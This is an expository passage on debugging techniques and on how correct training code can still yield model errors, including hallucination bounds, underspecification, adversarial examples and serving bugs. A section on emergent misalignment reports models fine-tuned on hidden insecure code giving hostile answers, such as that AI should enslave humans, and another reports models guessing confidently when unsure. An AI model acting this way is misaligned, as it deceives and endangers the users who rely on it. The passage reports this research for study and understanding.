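No algorithm can find the smallest possible slice of every program, so tools keep any statement that might matter. They can often remove more statements by considering a single run. Binkley and Gallagher's *Program Slicing* distinguishes the resulting dynamic slice, which is valid only for the input used in that run, from a static slice, which must hold for every input.

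People seem to slice programs in their heads. In an experiment Weiser reported in *Programmers use slices when debugging*, programmers debugging unfamiliar code grouped statements by the flow of data between them, even when the statements were far apart in the text.

### Delta debugging

The input can also contain much that is irrelevant to the failure. In July 1999 the developers of Mozilla, an open-source web browser, had more than 370 bug reports that nobody had yet reduced to the essentials. They promised a signed T-shirt to any volunteer who simplified 20 of them. Hildebrandt and Zeller showed in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (2000) that a computer could do this work by trial and error, using a method they called delta debugging.

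Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, compare simplifying an input that makes a program fail to investigating a plane crash by repeating the flight without the seats, then without the coffee machine, until only the parts relevant to the crash remain. Nobody would do this with real planes, but crashing a program again takes almost no effort.

The algorithm starts with an input that makes the program fail, cut into two pieces:

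1. Test each piece by itself. If one of them still causes the failure, throw away the rest and start again with that piece, cut in two.
2. Otherwise, test what is left when each piece in turn is missing. If the failure still occurs, discard the missing piece for good and continue with the others.
3. Otherwise, cut the input into twice as many pieces and go back to step 1.
4. Stop when the pieces can't get any smaller and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

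Suppose that a file has eight lines and that the program crashes only if lines 1, 7 and 8 are all present. The search then goes like this:

| Lines left | Size of pieces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | Four lines | Neither half causes a crash |
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | Two lines | No pair causes a crash, but the crash still occurs without 3 and 4 |
| 1 2 5 6 7 8 | Two lines | The crash still occurs without 5 and 6 |
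| 1 2 7 8 | Two lines | Neither pair causes a crash |
| 1 2 7 8 | One line | The crash still occurs without 2 |
| 1 7 8 | One line | Removing any line prevents the crash |

This takes fewer than twenty tests. The result isn't always the smallest input that causes the failure, because removing two lines together might preserve the failure even when removing either one alone does not. Testing every combination of lines would find the smallest input, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra line.

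A Mozilla user reported that the browser crashed after he opened a search page, printed it to a file with particular margins, and did the same again. Hildebrandt and Zeller repeated these steps with a recording tool, which saved 711 events, 95 of them user actions such as moving the mouse or pressing a key. In 21 minutes, 82 automatic test runs reduced the 95 actions to three: pressing Alt and P, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. The margins, the file name and the second printing were irrelevant to the crash.

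They then reduced the page itself, which had 896 lines of HTML, the language used to write web pages. After 57 tests a single line remained, which they shortened by hand to `<SELECT>`, the tag that creates a menu of choices. They had now reduced the bug report to printing a page with a menu.

In the worst case, the algorithm needs *n*² + 3*n* tests for an input of *n* parts, which would be more than 800,000 for those 896 lines, but the actual number depends on the bug. Hildebrandt and Zeller also fed random characters to standard Unix programs, and reduced one crashing input from a million characters to a single letter in 24 tests. Another program, flex, crashed on any stretch of at least 2,121 characters without a line break. The algorithm cut a million characters to 2,122 in 494 tests, then needed more than 10,000 tests to remove one more character.

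A programmer who has both a failing input and a working one can compare them. The 2002 version of the method removes parts from the failing input and adds parts to the working one until they are as similar as possible. For the Mozilla page, seven tests reduced the difference to one character, the `<` at the start of the tag. Similarly, a programmer with a tool like DejaVu can compare a schedule that loses a deposit with one that does not.

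Regehr notes in *Generalizing and Criticizing Delta Debugging* that this kind of reduction assumes a deterministic crash and an input that a computer can replay. If a crash occurs only half the time, the algorithm may keep an irrelevant line because the program happened not to crash when that line was removed. The method also doesn't locate the fault in the program's code, so a Mozilla developer would still have to find out why printing a menu crashed the browser.

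### Searching through old versions

If a program worked last month and fails today, some change in between is probably responsible. Most teams save every version of their code, so they can find the change by bisection, which is binary search applied to the program's history. With 1,000 changes, the programmer first tests the version after change 500. If it fails, one of the first 500 changes caused the failure. If it works, one of the last 500 did. Each further test halves the number of remaining changes, so ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

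The programmer doesn't need to understand the code, but does need a test that works on old versions. Each test result also has to be right. Suppose a version with the bug fails in nine runs out of ten, and five of the ten versions tested have the bug. If the programmer runs each version once, the chance of seeing the failure in all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In the other 41% of cases, a version with the bug passes the test and the search ends at the wrong change. Running each version several times makes this less likely.

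Bisection finds the change that made the failure appear, which may not be the change that introduced the fault. For the FFmpeg bug, searching for the first version that crashes would probably lead to the 2010 reorganisation rather than the original mistake in 2003.

### Scoring lines by the tests that execute them

When some of a program's tests fail and others pass, the fault is more likely to be in code that only the failing tests execute. Spectrum-based fault localisation uses this to score each line. A tool records which tests run each line, and a formula measures how closely that record matches the pattern of failures.

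Abreu, Zoeteweij and colleagues (2009), in *A practical evaluation of spectrum-based fault localization*, compared several formulas. The best was the Ochiai coefficient, which biologists already used to measure similarity:

score = *f* / √(*F* × *r*)

Here *f* is the number of failing tests that execute the line, *F* is the number of failing tests altogether, and *r* is the number of tests, passing or failing, that execute the line. With two failing and two passing tests, it gives these scores:

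| Tests that execute the line | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both failing, neither passing | 2 / √(2 × 2) | 1.00 |
| Both failing, one passing | 2 / √(2 × 3) | 0.82 |
| Both failing, both passing | 2 / √(2 × 4) | 0.71 |
| One failing, neither passing | 1 / √(2 × 1) | 0.71 |

The programmer reads the lines with the highest scores first. A passing test lowers a line's score but doesn't rule it out, since a program can execute a faulty line and still give the right answer. Abreu and colleagues illustrate this with a function that sorts fractions but swaps only their numerators. It still sorts 4/1, 2/2, 0/1 correctly because later swaps happen to correct the error. The faulty code ran in three of the six tests and caused one failure, which gave it a score of 1 / √(1 × 3), or 0.58, still the highest in the function.

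The method doesn't help find the bug in `average_positive`. Any test that includes a positive reading executes every line, whether it passes or fails, so all the lines have the same score. As in Heartbleed, the bug is a missing condition, which no test can execute.

Across 162 faulty versions of small C programs, Abreu and colleagues found that a programmer who followed the ranking could on average skip more than 80% of the code. In a program of a million lines, the remaining fifth would still be too much to read. The researchers also identified failed tests by running a correct version of each program, which a programmer with a real bug doesn't have. Researchers had planted most of those faults, and the methods that do best on planted faults have not been the best on real ones. Many collections of real bugs are now available for comparing methods. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (Zhu, Furth and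 colleagues, 2025) lists 151 collections of software defects.

*Programmers Should Still Use Slices When Debugging* compared this statistical approach with dynamic slicing on 37 real bugs in open-source C programs. Programmers would have to examine 14% of the code to reach the bug with slicing, and 30% with statistical scores. The best strategy was to look at the five highest-scoring places first and then turn to slices, which reduced the figure to 11%. These percentages measure only how much code a programmer would have to look at, and a programmer can look at a faulty line without recognising the bug. For example, an OpenSSL developer reviewed and accepted the code that caused Heartbleed.

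### What tests cannot show

All these methods begin with a failure, so they have nothing to trace when every test passes, even though the program may still contain bugs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said at the end of the 1960s that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

Testers can try every possible input only when a program has few of them. A function that takes one 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. A function that takes two has 2⁶⁴, and trying them all would take almost 600 years at a billion tests a second. Nearly all programs have too many inputs to test, so testers have to judge from a sample.

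Stephen Wolfram's *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026) investigates how misleading a sample can be, using Turing machines, which are some of the simplest programs that exist. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. A short table of rules uses the symbol in the cell and the machine's current state to determine what the head writes, which way it moves and the machine's next state. Wolfram's machines started with a binary number on the tape, and the result was the number on the tape when the head first moved to the right of its starting point.

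There are about three million Turing machines with two symbols and three states, and 8,934 of them compute *n* + 1 for every *n*. Others seem to compute it but fail on larger numbers. One gives the right answer for every number from 0 to 14 but returns 20 for 15 instead of 16. Among the about four billion machines with four states, one is right up to 62 but returns 72 for 63.

To add 1 to 15, which is 1111 in binary, a machine has to carry a digit past every 1 and produce 10000. The faulty machine produces 10100, with a stray 1 in the middle. Wolfram traced a similar bug in another machine, which returns 9 instead of 8 when given 7. Its head carries the digit correctly as it moves left, but on the way back it makes a few extra movements and writes wrong digits. This happens only when the number ends in three 1s.

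A tester who counted up from 0 and stopped at 14 would miss the first of these bugs. Random testing would do much better, because the machine is wrong for every number that ends in four 1s, or one number in sixteen. Fifty tests on large random numbers would have about a 4% chance of missing it. But Wolfram argues that bugs in other programs can be arbitrarily rare, so no fixed number of random tests is always enough. Patterns in mathematics can also hold for billions of cases before they fail. Primes that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1 until the 23,338,590,792nd prime, where the lead first changes.

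### Computational irreducibility and proof

Wolfram attributes these surprises to what he calls computational irreducibility. He argues that the results of some processes can't be found with less work than running them step by step, unlike the sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, which a simple formula gives. He believes that such processes are common even among very simple programs. If he is right, a tester often can't know what a program will do with an input without trying it.

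He then argues that useful programs cannot avoid the problem, because people would have no reason to run a program if they could foresee everything it would do. In his experience, a program with any unforeseeable behaviour tends to have a lot of it.

Formal proof can still establish some things for every input at once. Adding 1 in binary means changing the last 0 to 1 and all the 1s after it to 0s. To prove that a machine does this for every *n*, one can use mathematical induction, showing that it works when no 1s follow the last 0, and that if it works for some number of 1s, it also works for one more. Wolfram generated proofs by computer for all three types of two-state machine that compute *n* + 1, and reports that proofs for three-state machines are still manageable.

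Some programs can be proved correct even when their behaviour is complicated. Wolfram also studied cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that all update together by a fixed rule. He tested one rule that seems to double the length of a block of cells and found no mistake for any length up to 100,000, but he could not rule one out for longer blocks. Another doubling rule produced an equally messy pattern, but the pattern's outer edge could only stay still or move inwards. From this and one simple fact about the pattern inside, he showed that the rule always settles into the right result.

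The second rule is a good reply to Wolfram's stronger claim, that a complete proof of correctness is "essentially incompatible" with a program doing anything computationally significant. People can prove that a program sorts every list correctly without knowing the sorted version of a particular list, so they still have a reason to run it. To prove a program correct, they need to foresee only the properties in its specification. Wolfram accepts that some properties are predictable even in irreducible systems, so the dispute is over how often the properties people care about are predictable.

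His machines are also unlike most software. He examined every possible table of rules, whereas programmers try to write code that they and their colleagues can follow. Wolfram says that bugs in practice very often come from simple human slips, such as being off by one, which was the bug in `sample`. He extends his argument to neural networks, which his examples may match more closely. Training selects weights by how well they do on examples, much as someone might pick a Turing machine because it was right from 0 to 14.

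### What debugging needs from a program

The methods of debugging depend on four properties:

1. The program and its input have separable parts. Slicing achieves little if every statement affects every value. Delta debugging needs an input that still makes sense with pieces missing, and spectrum-based scores need tests that execute different lines.
2. Intermediate values have a meaning. Zeller could reject his second hypothesis because a list of two numbers should have a size of 2. If nobody knows what a value ought to be, stopping the program to look at it does not show whether it is wrong.
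3. Running the program again is cheap. Hildebrandt and Zeller needed 139 runs for the Mozilla bug, which took 35 minutes. If each run had taken a day, they would have needed more than four months.
4. Each run ends in a clear verdict. A crash is easy for a computer to recognise. A slightly wrong weather forecast is not, because of the oracle problem, and a search that relies on hundreds of automatic verdicts can go wrong if even one of them is mistaken.

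## How training produces errors when the code is correct

The one-weight model went wrong because of a typo in its examples, but correct training code can also produce errors from accurate data. Suppose that a gardener wants to predict whether seeds will sprout at a given temperature, and has tried ten trays:

| Temperature (°C) | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
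| Sprouted? | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The model is a single threshold temperature, and it predicts that seeds will sprout at any temperature above it. The training code tries the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring temperatures, counts how many of the ten trays each midpoint gets wrong, and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. A threshold of 14° gets all ten right. The gardener then puts an eleventh tray at 12°, and its seeds sprout even though the model predicts that they won't.

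A programmer who steps through the training code will see it try nine midpoints, count correctly and choose the best one. The seeds in fact sprout from 11° upwards, but the gardener had no tray between 10° and 18° that could have shown this. Small changes to the story give three other ways for correct code to produce a wrong answer:

| Source of error | What happens | An eleventh tray that the model gets wrong |
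|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | No tray stands between 10° and 18°, so the code has to guess where in the gap the threshold belongs | 12°, where seeds sprout |
| Noise in the data | The gardener forgets to water the tray at 18° and records "no", which moves the threshold to 19° | 16°, where seeds sprout |
| A model class that cannot express the rule | Seeds also fail above 35°, and a single threshold cannot mark both ends of a range | 40°, where seeds fail |
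| An objective that differs from the goal | The code counts mistakes about sprouting, but the gardener wants seedlings that survive | 27°, where seeds sprout and then die |

More trays would fix the first two errors. For the second, a few properly watered trays between 15° and 18° would outnumber the wrong record. More trays at 40° would not help a model with only one threshold, because it needs a second one. In the last case, more trays would only make the model better at predicting sprouting, so the gardener has to start recording which seedlings survive.

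### Turning a language model into a judge

All four sources also affect language models, where researchers have studied them most closely as causes of hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

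They argue that producing valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from errors, so any difficulty in judging text sets a minimum on the errors in writing it. To prove this, they use the language model itself as a judge:

1. Divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors.
2. Make a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors, all equally likely.
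3. Count a text as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors.

The result is a lower bound on the share of the model's own output that is wrong:

err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err_judge is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the training text that has a probability above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

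The proof has two cases, one for each kind of mistake the judge can make. The judge accepts an error when the model gives it a probability above the threshold of 1/|*E*|. That error appears in the test with a probability of only 1/(2|*E*|), so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The judge rejects a valid text when the model gives it a probability at or below the threshold. To within δ, the model must put the same total probability on texts at or below the threshold as the training data does. Valid texts can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total, and the rest falls on errors.

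For example, suppose people ask for the birthdays of strangers who never appear in the training text, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all, including the right dates that make up half the test items. Its error rate is therefore 0.5, and δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's real error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

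Training tends to make δ small. If the model produced outputs above the threshold more often than they occur in the training text, scaling down their probabilities by a common factor would reduce the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to that factor is δ, so δ is zero when training has reached a minimum. A model whose probabilities match the actual frequencies in this way is called calibrated.

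### Facts that appear once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can memorise the ones it has seen but can't work out the others. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often it will have to guess using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly the share of past observations that were of things seen exactly once. If a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings include 20 species seen only once, the next sighting has about a one in five chance of being a new species.

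For questions whose answers are random and independent of each other, the bound becomes

err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. *N* is the number of training examples, and the singleton rate sr is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *N*. The 2 is there because both the right date and "I don't know" count as valid answers.

If 20% of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday questions. How much the formula guarantees depends on the amount of data. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a δ of 0, it gives:

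| Training examples | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | none |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

The number of facts a model saw once can be used to estimate how many other facts it never saw. The model need not get the facts it saw once wrong, since it could memorise all of them. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data and picks at random when it has to guess. Its error rate is at most about sr, so the lower bound could hardly be higher.

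A language model guesses because its training text gives answers. For example, obituary writers state the date of birth and seldom write that they don't know it. A calibrated model outputs "I don't know" only as often as the phrase appears in its training text.

Models also repeat common misconceptions in the training text, which are a form of noise. Other errors arise because the model class cannot express the rule. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model can use only "out of" to predict what follows. Whatever probabilities it gives to "her mind" and "his mind", it must be wrong half the time on average. DeepSeek-V3 had a related difficulty when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3,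 probably because it processes tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### Ways around the bound

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions match those the training text answers. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be even higher when these assumptions fail. The proof also assumes that facts are random, but error rates can be lower when a model can infer some answers from others, because it needs to guess less often. The theory also does not distinguish between a biography with one wrong date and one with ten.

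The bound does not apply to a model that is badly calibrated. A program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and outputs "I don't know" for everything else never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, and limit their result to base models, which have only learned to predict text. Companies train base models further before releasing them. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this further training and less so after it.

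Another objection is that part of the theory might suggest that more data could eliminate hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier bound, without prompts or "I don't know" answers. According to *Innovation* (2026), one version of that bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough. The paper proves another bound that doesn't weaken in this way, based on how much probability the model gives to statements absent from its training text. If few of those statements are true, a model that produces them must often be wrong, however much text it was trained on.

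*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi and Wei, 2026) studies a more abstract problem, in which an algorithm sees more and more examples from an unknown language and must produce new sentences in that language. Other researchers had already shown that, for any countable collection of possible languages, some algorithm eventually stops making errors. This doesn't contradict the birthday result, because the algorithm can choose which sentences to produce, while a chatbot has to respond to the question somebody asks.

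### Tests that reward guessing

Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but developers judge models largely by tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of a date earns an average of 0.1 points by stating it and nothing by declining, so the tests reward guesses that users don't want. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer.

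"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. For *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.9.

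Recent models still guess a great deal. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five models seldom declined to answer, even on questions they were likely to get wrong. They answered 98.3% of clearly stated factual questions, and 39.1% of those answers were wrong. When the researchers removed the detail that identified what a question was about, the models asked for clarification only a third of the time, and 52.0% of the answers they did give were wrong. These figures depend on how hard the questions were, and they don't show that scoring causes the guessing.

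### Equal scores and different models

Every threshold between 10° and 18° gets the gardener's ten trays right. The code returned 14° only because its author had it try midpoints. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that training large models leaves a similar choice open. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data. Those models may behave very differently on examples from other sources.

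Their simplest case is a forecast of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* for which a person is infectious. Infections initially grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, and the early data determine only this rate. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 and a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early cases equally well. But in the model, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%.

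For a larger test, the researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the other random choices in training. The 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. A typical pair of models disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in more varied settings.

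D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the seed. The models' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. A hospital using that type of camera could therefore get a more or less accurate system depending on the seed.

Retraining with another seed may replace an error due to underspecification with a different one, but it will not remove an error that every good model learns from the training data. In one set of photographs, for example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions that they thought were cancerous. Any model that scores well on such photographs will use the ink, so retraining on them will produce the same mistake.

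Newer studies confirm that models with similar scores, together called a Rashomon set, can give different predictions for the same case. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found conflicting predictions for up to about half of the test cases. That measure counts a case even if only one model's prediction differs from the rest, so the predictions of two models picked at random would differ less often. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that earlier work found the most variation near the boundary between two answers, and more variation for people from minority groups.

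Language models trained with different random seeds vary less where they have plenty of examples. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of such models. During training, the models became more alike, then drew apart, then slowly became more alike again, though the smaller ones never completed this last step. They agreed more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), three models with different seeds gave very similar results on most of 3,264 combinations of grammar tests and training conditions. The larger disagreements tended to be on tests where accuracy was lower.

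### Adversarial examples as bugs or features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) claimed that adversarial examples, such as a subtly altered photograph of a dog that a classifier labels a cat, contain real evidence for the wrong label. According to the paper, photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict what is in them but that people don't notice. A classifier learns these patterns because they improve its accuracy, and a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Researchers had generally regarded adversarial examples as aberrations caused by statistical flukes in the training data or by the enormous number of possible images.

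They tested the idea by deliberately mislabelling images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes:

1. They chose a new class for each training picture, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. They altered the picture imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat.
3. They gave it the label "cat", so that to a person the whole training set looked wrong.
4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

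If the alterations were meaningless, the new classifier should have learned nothing useful. It did far better than the 10% expected from guessing, and did so on a second set of images as well:

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

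The last row is the most persuasive. If all dogs have the label "cat", a classifier that learns what dogs look like will get real dogs wrong. The faint patterns must therefore have been useful enough to outweigh the misleading visible features. Gabriel Goh found, in a response to the paper, that a little of the accuracy in the random version may come from visible features.

Preetum Nakkiran replied by constructing a different kind of adversarial example. These examples fooled the classifier he made them for but not other classifiers, and a new classifier trained on them did not learn to recognise ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist and said their experiment had never ruled out other causes. Their title therefore claims more than the evidence supports.

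"Bug" has an unusual meaning in this dispute. Nakkiran's adversarial examples exploit quirks of one set of weights, and nobody has suggested that correcting the source code would remove them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both categories and describes "adversarial bugs" as blind spots of a particular trained model.

There is some evidence that people can perceive the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, their accuracy was well above chance.

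In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis propose that adversarial examples arise from how networks store information. A network may represent more features than it has numbers to hold them, so the features overlap and changing one slightly changes others. An attacker could combine many of these small changes into a large one. In small artificial networks, reducing the overlap made the network harder to fool, and training the network to resist attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they tested only whether such training reduced the overlap. A related paper, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), also relies on small artificial models and public image sets. Gorton and Lewis say that researchers have reached no consensus on the mechanism.

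### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Training can also change behaviour that the training examples don't cover. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., *Nature*, 2026) describes the experiment and later results.

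Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with a security vulnerability but no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new tasks, while the original rarely did. The researchers then repeatedly asked it eight unrelated questions, including a request for philosophical thoughts about AI. In 20% of its answers it said something harmful or hostile, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The researchers selected these questions, so the rates don't describe ordinary conversations.

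Three comparisons narrow down the cause:

- Training on secure code did not have this effect.
- Training a model to comply with harmful requests made it comply with them, but did not make it hostile in general.
- Training on the same insecure code had no such effect if the user had asked for vulnerable code, for example for a lesson on security.

In the last comparison, the model learned to produce the same code as in the main experiment, but the requests were different, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the important factor is the intention the examples imply. Hiding a vulnerability from a user who asked for help is bad behavior, but supplying one on request for teaching is not.

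The effect also occurred when the training data contained no code. The researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. It often added numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then trained GPT-4o on the sequences without that instruction. The trained model also gave harmful answers, especially when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

One explanation is that a language model has already learned from its original training how various kinds of character speak, including villains, and that fine-tuning makes one kind more prominent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found internal patterns linked to deception and manipulation that became stronger in four open models. Artificially strengthening individual patterns made models that had not had the bad fine-tuning give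 harmful answers up to 62% of the time. Weakening the patterns returned the badly fine-tuned models nearly to normal.

The remedy is less reliable than this suggests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two experiments by Drake and Eberstadt. In one, removing such a pattern while training a small set of additional weights reduced the rate of harmful answers from 4.75% to 1.6%. In the other, pushing a model away from the pattern while training all its weights raised the rate from about 24% to about 51%, apparently because training overcompensated. The paper also cites Rao and others, who argue that the evidence for emergent misalignment and for its repair is weaker than researchers have reported.

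The result can also be seen as a case of underspecification. The 6,000 examples could fit both a model that hides vulnerabilities only when it writes code and a model that is malicious in general. They do not rule out the second, because none shows the model answering an ordinary question well.

### Looking for the wrong line

In each of these cases, the training code reduces the loss on the examples it receives, which is what a programmer reviewing it would check. Another team's correct version could produce the same errors. In the birthday case, the guesses result from successful training, because a base model that never guessed would be worse at predicting text that states birthdays.

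Two of the gardener's errors can still be traced to specific lines of code. One line limits the model to a single threshold, and another counts mistakes about sprouting. Changing either would change the predictions. But both lines do what the programmer intended, and both would be right for a gardener who keeps a cool greenhouse and only needs to know what will sprout. The mistake was choosing them for this gardener's problem, as when a programmer correctly codes the wrong specification.

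The other errors can't be traced to even a questionable line of code. No instruction refers to the trays that the gardener never planted. Two retinal models were trained with the same code but different seeds, and neither seed is incorrect. In the experiments with insecure code, changing what users had asked for was enough to prevent the hostile answers.

A bug in the code that reads the gardener's records could still produce the same threshold of 19° as the unwatered tray.

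## Ordinary bugs in the code that trains and runs models

A language model's strange answers, like the gardener's wrong predictions, can have more than one possible cause. Some have come from ordinary bugs, in one case a wrong sign in the training code.

### A reversed reward

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to continue pieces of text cheerfully. People judged its continuations, a second model learned to predict their ratings, and training adjusted the language model to earn high predicted ratings. The researchers also subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's writing moved away from natural language:

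score = predicted rating − penalty

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe what happened when they reorganised the code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, because the penalty would have become a bonus for unnatural text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out there. Invented numbers for three continuations show the difference:

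| Continuation | Rating | Penalty | Correct score | Whole score reversed | Penalty reversed as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 2 | 1 | **1** | -1 | -3 |
| Obscene sentence | -3 | 1 | -4 | 4 | **2** |
| Gibberish | -1 | 10 | -11 | **11** | -9 |

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward in a training run. The bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for straying from natural text, so the model learned to write fluent text that people would rate badly. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run, as workers in a Toyota factory can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

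The obscenity came from a coding mistake and was not a learned error, because correcting the signs and training again would remove it. The mistake was not apparent from the text, which was fluent, so a reader might have concluded that the model had picked up obscenity from its training data.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

A bug in the code that runs a finished model can also spoil its answers, even though the weights are exactly as they should be. In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three bugs that overlapped in time:

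| Bug | Effect | Share of requests | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing, from 5 August | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 0.8% for the model Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | New routing rules from 4 September |
| Wrong server settings, from 25 August | Very unlikely tokens sometimes got high probabilities, such as Thai characters in an English answer | No published figure | Old settings restored on 2 September |
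| Faulty token selection, from late August | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | No published figure | Old code restored on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

The routing bug became much worse on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they distributed requests among servers. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as their earlier ones, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none.

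The token-selection bug had a longer history. The chips calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, which made that token disappear from the list of candidates. Engineers noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.

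The workaround had also been hiding a bug in another operation, which quickly finds an approximate list of the most probable tokens. This operation was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but for certain batch sizes it returned completely wrong results. The failures changed depending on which unrelated operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, which makes this a Heisenbug. The engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the failure on the company's specialised chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors. The engineers switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough to use.

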